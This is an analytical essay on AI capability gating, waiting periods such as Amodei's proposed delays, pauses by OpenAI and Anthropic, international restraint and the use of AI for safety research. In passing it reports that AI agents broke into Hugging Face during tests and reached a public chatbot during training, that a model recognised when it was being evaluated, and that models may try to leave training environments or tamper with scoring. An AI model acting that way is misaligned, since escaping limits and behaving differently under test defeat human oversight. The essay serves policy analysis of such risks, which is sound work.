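A threshold based on computing power is the easiest to check, but it goes out of date as training needs less computation. Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They doubt that a regulator could easily keep such thresholds up to date, and prefer laws that cover large AI developers rather than particular models.

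Their approach would settle which companies have to use gates, but not when a company has to stop. A threshold on measured capability is more useful for that because it is closer to the danger people fear, and a threshold on risk is closer still. A model that finds security flaws is less dangerous after defenders have repaired most of them, so the same capability might justify strict safeguards one year and lighter ones the next. But a threshold on risk is also easy to abuse, because a company that wants to go ahead can assume that its safeguards work well, and few outsiders will be able to prove otherwise.

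Regulators could use computing power or company size to decide which developers have to run tests, capability to decide which safeguards those developers need, and an estimate of the remaining risk to decide whether they may continue.

### Gates on training, internal use and release

A gate on release protects the public from misuse, but it can't stop a model from causing harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so no rule about release could have prevented the break-in. Thieves could also steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them.

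Gates on internal use deal with some of these dangers. They matter most when the model can work on the company's monitoring, its security or the next generation of AI. Employees can give a model access to these but ordinary customers can't, so internal use can be more dangerous than release for a system that might try to take control.

A gate on training comes earliest and can prevent a dangerous model from being created. But the developer has to decide whether to proceed before it can test the finished model, so it must rely on forecasts and on evidence from weaker models.

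In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and paid less attention to their development. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

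### From if-then commitments to law

The modern form of gating comes from "if-then commitments", which Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under these commitments, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying development or release if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must not be able to get that help from it easily. Karnofsky calls a capability that triggers such a requirement a tripwire.

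The idea appealed to people who disagreed about AI risk, because even someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away can accept a rule that takes effect only when one appears. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025.

Models began to reach the companies' thresholds soon afterwards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from that spring. Anthropic added protections against misuse and theft when it released Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" level for help with cyberattacks, set below the real threshold to give the company time to prepare. Newman and colleagues objected that private companies were deciding alone what counted as safe enough.

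Legislators have since turned parts of this practice into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the companies still choose most of the thresholds.

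In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law that would let the US government block a model that failed mandatory safety tests, or reverse its release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). In September, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow the growth of capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the checkpoints he had in mind. Once a model reached a certain capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before taking it further or deploying it.

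### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gated its work on GPT-6 Astra at several points. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until late August.

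On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began the general rollout with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It planned to gradually widen access and loosen these restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

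Giving defenders the strongest tools first lets them fix flaws in important software before attackers have anything comparable. The order of access matters more here than the total delay, because keeping the tools from everyone for six months would leave the flaws in place.

These restrictions mainly guard against misuse by limiting what customers can get Astra to do. They don't limit what Astra might do by itself while OpenAI trains and tests it. The Critical label also came after the model existed, too late to affect the decision to create that level of capability.

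The evidence at the gate was also poor. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it, which makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict gating procedure would treat such a result as a failure, because the developer has not shown that the model is safe.

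### Amodei's waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes rules for the time between one generation of AI and the next. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers must slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. He proposes five principles for a law covering the leading developers, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

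1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block release, internal use or further training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
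4. Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds. He proposes no values.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to improve the next generation of AI. Amodei treats this as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and he does not object to that. At the other end, an AI could build its successor, which would build another, with no human involved and nobody understanding the result. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

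His proposed law would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. They could still use the model for safety work during that time, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Like a control rod in a nuclear reactor, the rule would slow AI-driven improvement of AI without necessarily stopping it.

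Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version on its own. Under the rule quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Staff can still use the model for safety and security research if the company has cleared it for internal use. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the period. He calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic hasn't made it a permanent commitment.

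The company also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

A law based on these ideas would have to define when training ends, because developers often keep adjusting a model for months, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run may already be very capable. It would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities" with a number and a fixed point of comparison. Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones.

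Outsiders would struggle to check compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece on the September essay, compares a speed limit on self-improvement with the arms treaties that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the company could see from its records what the new model was working on. The waiting period therefore depends on Amodei's other proposal, embedded evaluators.

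### How much time a waiting period buys

The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly developers can build the next generation. If they take c days to build it with help from the current one, and must first wait w days, then

generations per year = 365 / (c + w)

| Waiting period | Generations per year if building takes 90 days | If building takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 12.2 |
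| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.0 |

With a 90-day build, the 14-day wait removes about one generation in seven, and the 90-day wait removes half. When the build shrinks to 30 days, both waits remove a larger share, but progress still speeds up, from 3.5 to 8.3 generations a year with the 14-day wait and from 2.0 to 3.0 with the 90-day wait.

A waiting period also limits how many generations of AI a developer can produce each year. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. A 14-day wait is therefore a weak limit in the situation that Amodei wants to prevent.

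These figures leave out any work on the next model done during the wait. Anthropic's rule restricts only the new model, so in practice staff could go on preparing data and running experiments with the old one. Suppose research goes 25 percent faster with the new model than with the old one. During a 14-day wait, staff using the old model would do work that would have taken about 11 days with the new one, so the developer would lose only about 3 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 18 days and could still build 3.4 generations a year instead of the 2.0 in the table.

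The rule has more effect after a large leap. If the new model made research four times as fast, the developer would lose more than 10 of the 14 days. This is useful because people most need time to study a new model after a large leap.

Counting generations can also be misleading, because a developer limited to two generations a year instead of four may try to make each one twice as large an advance. A fixed wait per generation therefore encourages larger steps, which are more dangerous. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring longer waits for larger increases in capability.

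Häggström, a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, used a similar calculation to argue that the 14-day rule is nearly worthless. He assumed that six more generations would take AI from the start of rapid self-improvement to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He also assumed that no progress would happen during the waits, which favours Anthropic, and he thinks six generations may be too many. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would add between 360 and 540 days.

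His calculation shows how little the voluntary rule adds, but it leaves out what people might learn during the wait. If testers find something alarming, the developer can stay at that generation for much longer than 14 days, but the testers need enough time to find it. According to *A machine without a Sabbath*, a Times of Israel blog post, METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how fast its AI was progressing. An investigation of that length would fit inside a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and after 14 days it would have barely started.

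Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers even the longer waits far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. With 90-day waits, a developer would need about twenty generations of models to gain five years, and would almost certainly have built superintelligence long before then.

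### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the proposal is based on two principles. The limits would rise over time as safety measures improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further.

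Requiring developers to show their safeguards at each threshold is the usual form of capability gating. The limit on how much smarter than people AI should become is more unusual, because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman think people might lose control of a system they cannot understand even if it is trying to do what they want, so a developer could pass every alignment test and still have to stop. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to set the limit.

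The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI chose it because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring had to improve before they crossed each threshold.

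OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2 and the one after it 1/8, its perplexity over the two words would be the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

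Perplexity has some advantages for gating. Developers can measure it throughout training, and it changes fairly smoothly, so they could see a threshold approaching. It is also more general than a test of one skill. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki himself acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity does not capture the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. The figures OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, so nobody outside can verify them.

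Perplexity is also a single score, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in the abilities that make AI dangerous. A developer might use it to decide when to run more demanding tests, but it could not replace them. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Amodei's proposal is closer to something a legislature could pass, because it names a waiting period and gives an agency the power to block models. But neither proposal specifies the level of capability at which developers must stop, which is the most important number.

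### How gates fail

A developer can pass a threshold before its tests reveal it, and this is most likely when progress accelerates. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* warns that progress might become much faster just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and older alignment methods stop working. It recommends that companies track how fast their software is improving, as an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research.

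An early-warning level helps only if it is far enough below the real threshold. Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year and the developer runs full tests every six months, so a model could gain 7.5 points between tests. If the tests might also underestimate capability by 5 points, the warning level should be at least 12.5 points below the real threshold. If progress becomes three times as fast, the developer has to widen that gap to 27.5 points or test every two months. Other warning signs are scores close to the maximum on the hardest tests and capabilities that customers discover after release.

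Anthropic has acted on a forecast of this kind. In November 2026, according to the blog post in The Times of Israel, it told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that substantially speeds up AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on any model then in use. METR had found that progress on benchmarks was about 1.9 times as fast as before. When progress is this fast, it is sensible to count a threshold as met before a model has clearly passed it.

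Dangerous capability can also appear during training, before any gate on internal use or release applies. The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, because the model takes actions and may have access to real tools. InfoCom describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Developers should watch for models that try to leave their training environment, interfere with scoring or get access they do not need. They need to treat the training run as a form of use, with its own limits on access and someone ready to stop it. Testing checkpoints helps too, but the model can change a good deal between checkpoints.

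The exemption for safety work creates a different problem, because safety research often makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. An AI that finds errors in another AI's work can help make that AI safer, but developers can also use the error reports to train a more capable model. Even securing a company's software may produce better tools for its capability researchers.

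A developer could let new models do safety work but keep the results away from its capability teams until the waiting period ends. Banning the models from this work would give up one of the best reasons to have them. Evaluators could look for signs of abuse, such as a growing share of computing power going to exempt projects, or "safety" results appearing in the next training run within days. Some cases would still be unclear. If a new method makes a model both more honest and better at mathematics, the developer, which has a strong interest in the outcome, has to decide which team owns it.

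Finally, developers may loosen a gate's requirements when they reach it. A written commitment does little good if the company can change it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause when it revised its policy in 2026.

However, revising a commitment does not always mean weakening it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the early commitments as first versions that companies should try out and keep improving. The science was too immature for anyone to get them right at the start, and waiting for it to mature could have taken decades. He suggests that critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and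 whether they resolve the important open questions.

Outsiders can usually tell whether a company is improving or weakening its safety rules by the timing and direction of the change. A company is improving them if it discovers a flawed test months before its models reach the threshold and replaces it with a harder one. If it raises the threshold just after a model has passed it, or removes a safeguard without adding another, it is probably weakening the rules to release a product. Evaluators could make this easier to see by keeping the old thresholds and reporting how each new model would have done under them.

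A law would take the decision away from the developer, but companies could still follow it in form only. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, supports Amodei's risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic has written one framework to comply with California's law while keeping another as its real policy. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

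An evaluator who finds that a condition has not been met also needs the power to act. Under Anthropic's present 14-day rule, the company decides when the wait begins, which models it covers and what counts as safety work. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency lengthen the wait or block the model, and the developer could not overrule the agency even if a rival was about to release something better.

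## Holding a limit while other developers continue

When a developer stops at a limit, its rivals can keep going. If a less careful rival is three months behind, it will have an equally capable system in about three months. After that, the developer's caution no longer keeps such systems from being used.

### How long one developer can pause

A developer's lead over its nearest less careful rival limits the total time it can spend paused, because each month of pausing shortens that lead by a month. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

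In the table, "a few months" means three months. The table assumes that the developer stops completely and its rivals continue at their usual speed.

| Length of pause | Position against an American rival 3 months behind | Position against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.5 months ahead | 5.5 to 11.5 months ahead |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 months ahead | 4.6 to 10.6 months ahead |
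| 90 days | Level | 3 to 9 months ahead |
| 6 months | 3 months behind | Level to 6 months ahead |
| 1 year | 9 months behind | 6 months behind to level |

A developer with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and stay ahead, but a 90-day pause uses up the whole lead. To stay ahead through a six-month pause, it would need its American rival to pause too, and a year-long pause would also require Chinese developers to pause.

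Agreement helps because how long a developer can pause without being overtaken depends on its lead over the nearest developer that won't stop. If all the leading American companies paused together, they could do so for 6 to 12 months instead of about three.

Short pauses add up. If a developer waits 14 days after training each generation, and each wait delays it by the full 14 days, a three-month lead will be gone after seven generations. Faster progress can also shorten a lead, even if the gap in capability stays the same. On the scale used earlier, where capability rises by 15 points a year, a three-month lead is 3.75 points. If everyone's rate of progress triples, a rival can cover those 3.75 points in one month.

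The danger of losing the lead depends on how close the rival's next model is to the danger threshold. If that model is still well below it, the developer mainly loses customers and influence. Amodei argues that a company can improve its rivals' safety practices somewhat from behind, but can do more when it is ahead. Near the threshold, a developer that falls behind may leave the most dangerous step to whoever is least careful.

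### How quickly Chinese developers would catch up

The calculation may be too pessimistic about China, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind now, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation). They can also buy the same training data months later at a much lower price, and pick up methods that American companies have already tested.

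Part of this estimate comes from the think tank IFP. It found that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also found that distillation cuts this lead by about half. If American companies stopped producing new models, Chinese companies would soon have less to copy. On these figures, they would need roughly 7 to 13 months to reach the present American frontier.

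Slowing down may also shrink the American lead less than it seems. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of a 13-month lead.

IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps, so these numbers are uncertain. ChinaTalk also thinks China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. And the argument does not apply to a single American company whose nearest rival is American.

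### Restraint by companies and governments

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, devotes the tenth essay of his series to capability restraint. He writes that a company acting alone can either "burn a lead", by using up its advantage on safety work, or drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. But if every company races to gain a lead it can burn later, none may gain much of a lead. A company that drops out can still publish safety research, though the remaining companies continue to create the danger.

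Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country. A government agency could stop any company from taking the next step until the company had made a good enough case that the step was safe. The agency could read a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, and it would not need to build AI itself, just as aviation regulators don't build aircraft.

Restraint between countries is harder, but Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate how hard. They often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In his counterexample, country A expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if country B does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If B is rushing, A has good reason to rush too. If B is holding back, rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, so A may prefer to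 hold back. Each country then wants to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt. A country that races because it assumes the other will cheat can cause the race it feared.

The outcome depends on how much A would dislike a world led by B. Suppose A values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, and a shared world at the midpoint between 100 and the value it places on a world led by B. Rushing while B holds back is worth 50 to A. Holding back together is worth more only if A values a world led by B at more than about 11. A government that considers defeat almost as bad as extinction would therefore rush even if its rival had stopped. So would a government that didn't believe in the danger, as Carlsmith points out.

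Countries that wanted to cooperate would still need a way to approve the next step. An international body would have to examine the leading country's methods to judge whether its next system was safe, and that country would expect some of the body's staff to be working for its rivals. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle. The countries could instead share their methods openly, though the leader would lose much of its advantage, or ban all progress, which would leave them with no agreed way to resume it.

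He thinks a large coalition that controlled AI chips could probably hold a limit for at least a few years. After that, better training methods would let outsiders catch up. He uses an estimate of this improvement that is close to the threefold yearly fall in computation described earlier. Under that estimate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half.

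### The costs and dangers of restraint

Restraint could also concentrate too much power in a few actors. Carlsmith worries most about plans that merge all AI development into one project, or that rely on one country becoming strong enough to impose the limit on everyone else. He discusses a 2024 proposal by Amodei in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. Such a coalition might be able to enforce a limit on dangerous AI, but nobody else would be able to stop it from abusing its power.

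A badly designed limit could help authoritarian states by slowing down only democracies. Carlsmith thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. The risk can be reason enough to reject a particular agreement, but he doesn't think it defeats the case for restraint.

Even a limit that everyone obeyed would delay whatever benefits safe superintelligence could bring. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith estimates the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. He calculates that if superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of delay to achieve that easily.

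Carlsmith contrasts this with a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concluded that they should accept a delay of a few years at most, even if the risk started at 99 percent, because how long it is worth waiting depends on how fast the risk is falling. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and would wait longer. But he agrees that a limit should not stay in place until someone has proved that AI is safe, because the other risks continue in the meantime.

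### When to use a limited pause

A developer that can delay for only three months has to decide when to do so. Carlsmith suggests saving the delay for the usable window. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes research in the window five times as fast as it is today. Three months there would then produce as much research as 15 months at today's pace.

An earlier pause would give companies and governments practice at holding back, but it would use up time that would yield more research later. On the same figures, a developer that used one month now would have two left for the window, and would get 11 months' worth of research in total instead of 15. The early month would make up for that loss if it added more than about 0.8 months to the time available later.

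A public pause could easily add that much if it persuaded a rival to make the same commitment or helped to pass a law, but a pause that nobody else knew about probably would not.

Waiting also has risks. A rival's next model may wipe out the lead before the developer has used it. Carlsmith adds that the world may become more dangerous as AI helps more people make biological weapons, which would make a late pause riskier than an early one. On balance, a developer with a small lead should probably keep its early pauses short and public, and save most of its time for the window.

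### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pausing development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the lead calculation. It also means the policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause when pausing would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

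Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a critic's blog, gives the dates as February to June and quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company can delay releasing a finished model and still train the next one.

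Axios reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. By 25 September, after another incident, it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI later said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards.

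On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model gains its basic abilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

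UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

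Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The post also points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and that it released two updated models on 9 November. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, because companies can face legal penalties for making false statements to investors. It also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before Google released a stronger model in mid-November. Anthropic kept to the delay after Google's release, which is better evidence of its willingness to hold back than the original decision.

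These episodes show that two leading companies will interrupt valuable work for safety reasons, sometimes before anything has gone wrong, but not that either would stop for long. Where the companies have said how long a training delay lasted, it was between two and about six weeks, well within a three-month lead. A company that loses first place for six weeks can expect to regain it. If it paused for a year, it could lose its customers, its best staff and the income that pays for its safety research. Anthropic also has to answer to public shareholders, since it listed on the stock market on 19 November.

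Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained how he would find this out. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it covered every relevant developer, because Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might get ahead.

### Laws and agreements under discussion

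A federal law could stop American companies from overtaking one another during a pause, but Amodei's five principles only outline one. He wants the law to set a minimum standard that individual states could exceed. He also supports three bills intended to slow China's progress. The bills would lengthen the American lead without requiring anyone in America to speed up, but they need other countries' cooperation. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports Dutch opposition to a measure that would further restrict China's access to chips. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers depend on.

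For now, American companies have the voluntary White House accord. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed it and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards. These measures could help reveal a dangerous model, but they don't commit any company to stop when its rivals stop.

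The leading companies have also discussed regulating themselves. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan later reported that the body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Common standards would address OpenAI's complaint that it cannot tell what its rivals are doing. But FINRA has power over stockbrokers because the law requires most of them to join. AI companies could ignore a purely voluntary body, and the least careful company would have the most reason to do so.

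The United States and China have discussed a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but this is far from an agreement to stop at the same point. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, according to The National. Such a coalition might develop useful rules, but Carlsmith assumes that no coalition could hold a worldwide limit without either the United States or China.

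### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state's attempt to dominate the world through AI threatens everyone else's survival, whether that state keeps control of its AI or loses it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to begin.

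The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the major powers already deter each other in this way. To make this deterrence more stable, they recommend that states state in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what goes on inside them.

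Deterrence of this kind doesn't require trust or a treaty. Carlsmith thinks it has a serious advantage because it could grow out of existing rivalries, but he also thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because it works only as long as states cannot defend their projects against sabotage. Every leading developer has good reason to build such defences. The secure computing clusters that Anthropic has set up to prevent theft of its weights would probably also make its training runs harder to sabotage. A state that believed its defences were good enough could go ahead with its project, so its rivals might attack before those defences were finished.

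States would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as going too far. AI capability usually rises through a series of new models, none of which is obviously a bid for dominance. A state that waits for clear proof of such a bid may act too late, but bombing a data centre over an ordinary training run may start a war between nuclear powers.

Sabotage might work better for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. Carlsmith suggests that states could build their approved data centres where the other parties could attack them if cooperation broke down. Each state would then know beforehand which act would provoke an attack and what the target would be. A war could still follow, but would be less likely to start from a misunderstanding.

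## Using AI for safety research at each step

Pausing at a gate is useful only if people learn enough during the pause to make the next step safer. In a 90-day pause, a developer can fix security flaws and repeat its tests. But it also has to work out how to align a more capable system than any it has built, and its human researchers probably can't do that in 90 days. Some developers therefore plan to have their current AI do much of the research.

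### The two feedback loops

According to Carlsmith, two feedback loops will determine whether this works. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, which then speeds up development further. In the safety loop, a developer uses AI that is already safe to improve its safety methods, its estimates of risk and its ability to restrain capability development. These improvements let the developer safely use more capable AI, which can help even more.

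The safety loop has to either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Suppose a developer's best model scores 100 points on the invented scale used earlier, and the developer could safely use one that scored 110. If both numbers rise by 15 points a year, the 10-point margin stays the same. If AI then makes capability research three times as fast but safety research only one and a half times as fast, capability rises by 45 points a year and the safe limit by 22.5, so the margin is gone in a little over five months. The developer can keep its margin by getting safety research up to triple speed too (outpacing), or by halving the growth in capability (restraining).

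Carlsmith points out that a developer that stops building more capable AI also stops getting better AI for its safety research. During a long pause, that research can go only as fast as existing AI allows.

### From Leike's proposal to the plans of 2025

In March 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He considered this a more modest goal than a complete solution to alignment, which he thought might be beyond human ability.

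OpenAI acknowledged the main danger in its own alignment plan that year. In a passage copied on dmm's blog, it warned that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless they are properly aligned, which is the bootstrapping problem applied to research.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a huge scale to align more capable systems step by step.

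Leike told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He thought he didn't need to know, because each generation of AI only had to help align the next. He was also optimistic because, like Christiano, he believed judging research is easier than producing it.

The programme lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found no named successor to the team at OpenAI. The programme's end is therefore evidence of how a company sets priorities under commercial pressure, but little evidence of whether the plan could have worked.

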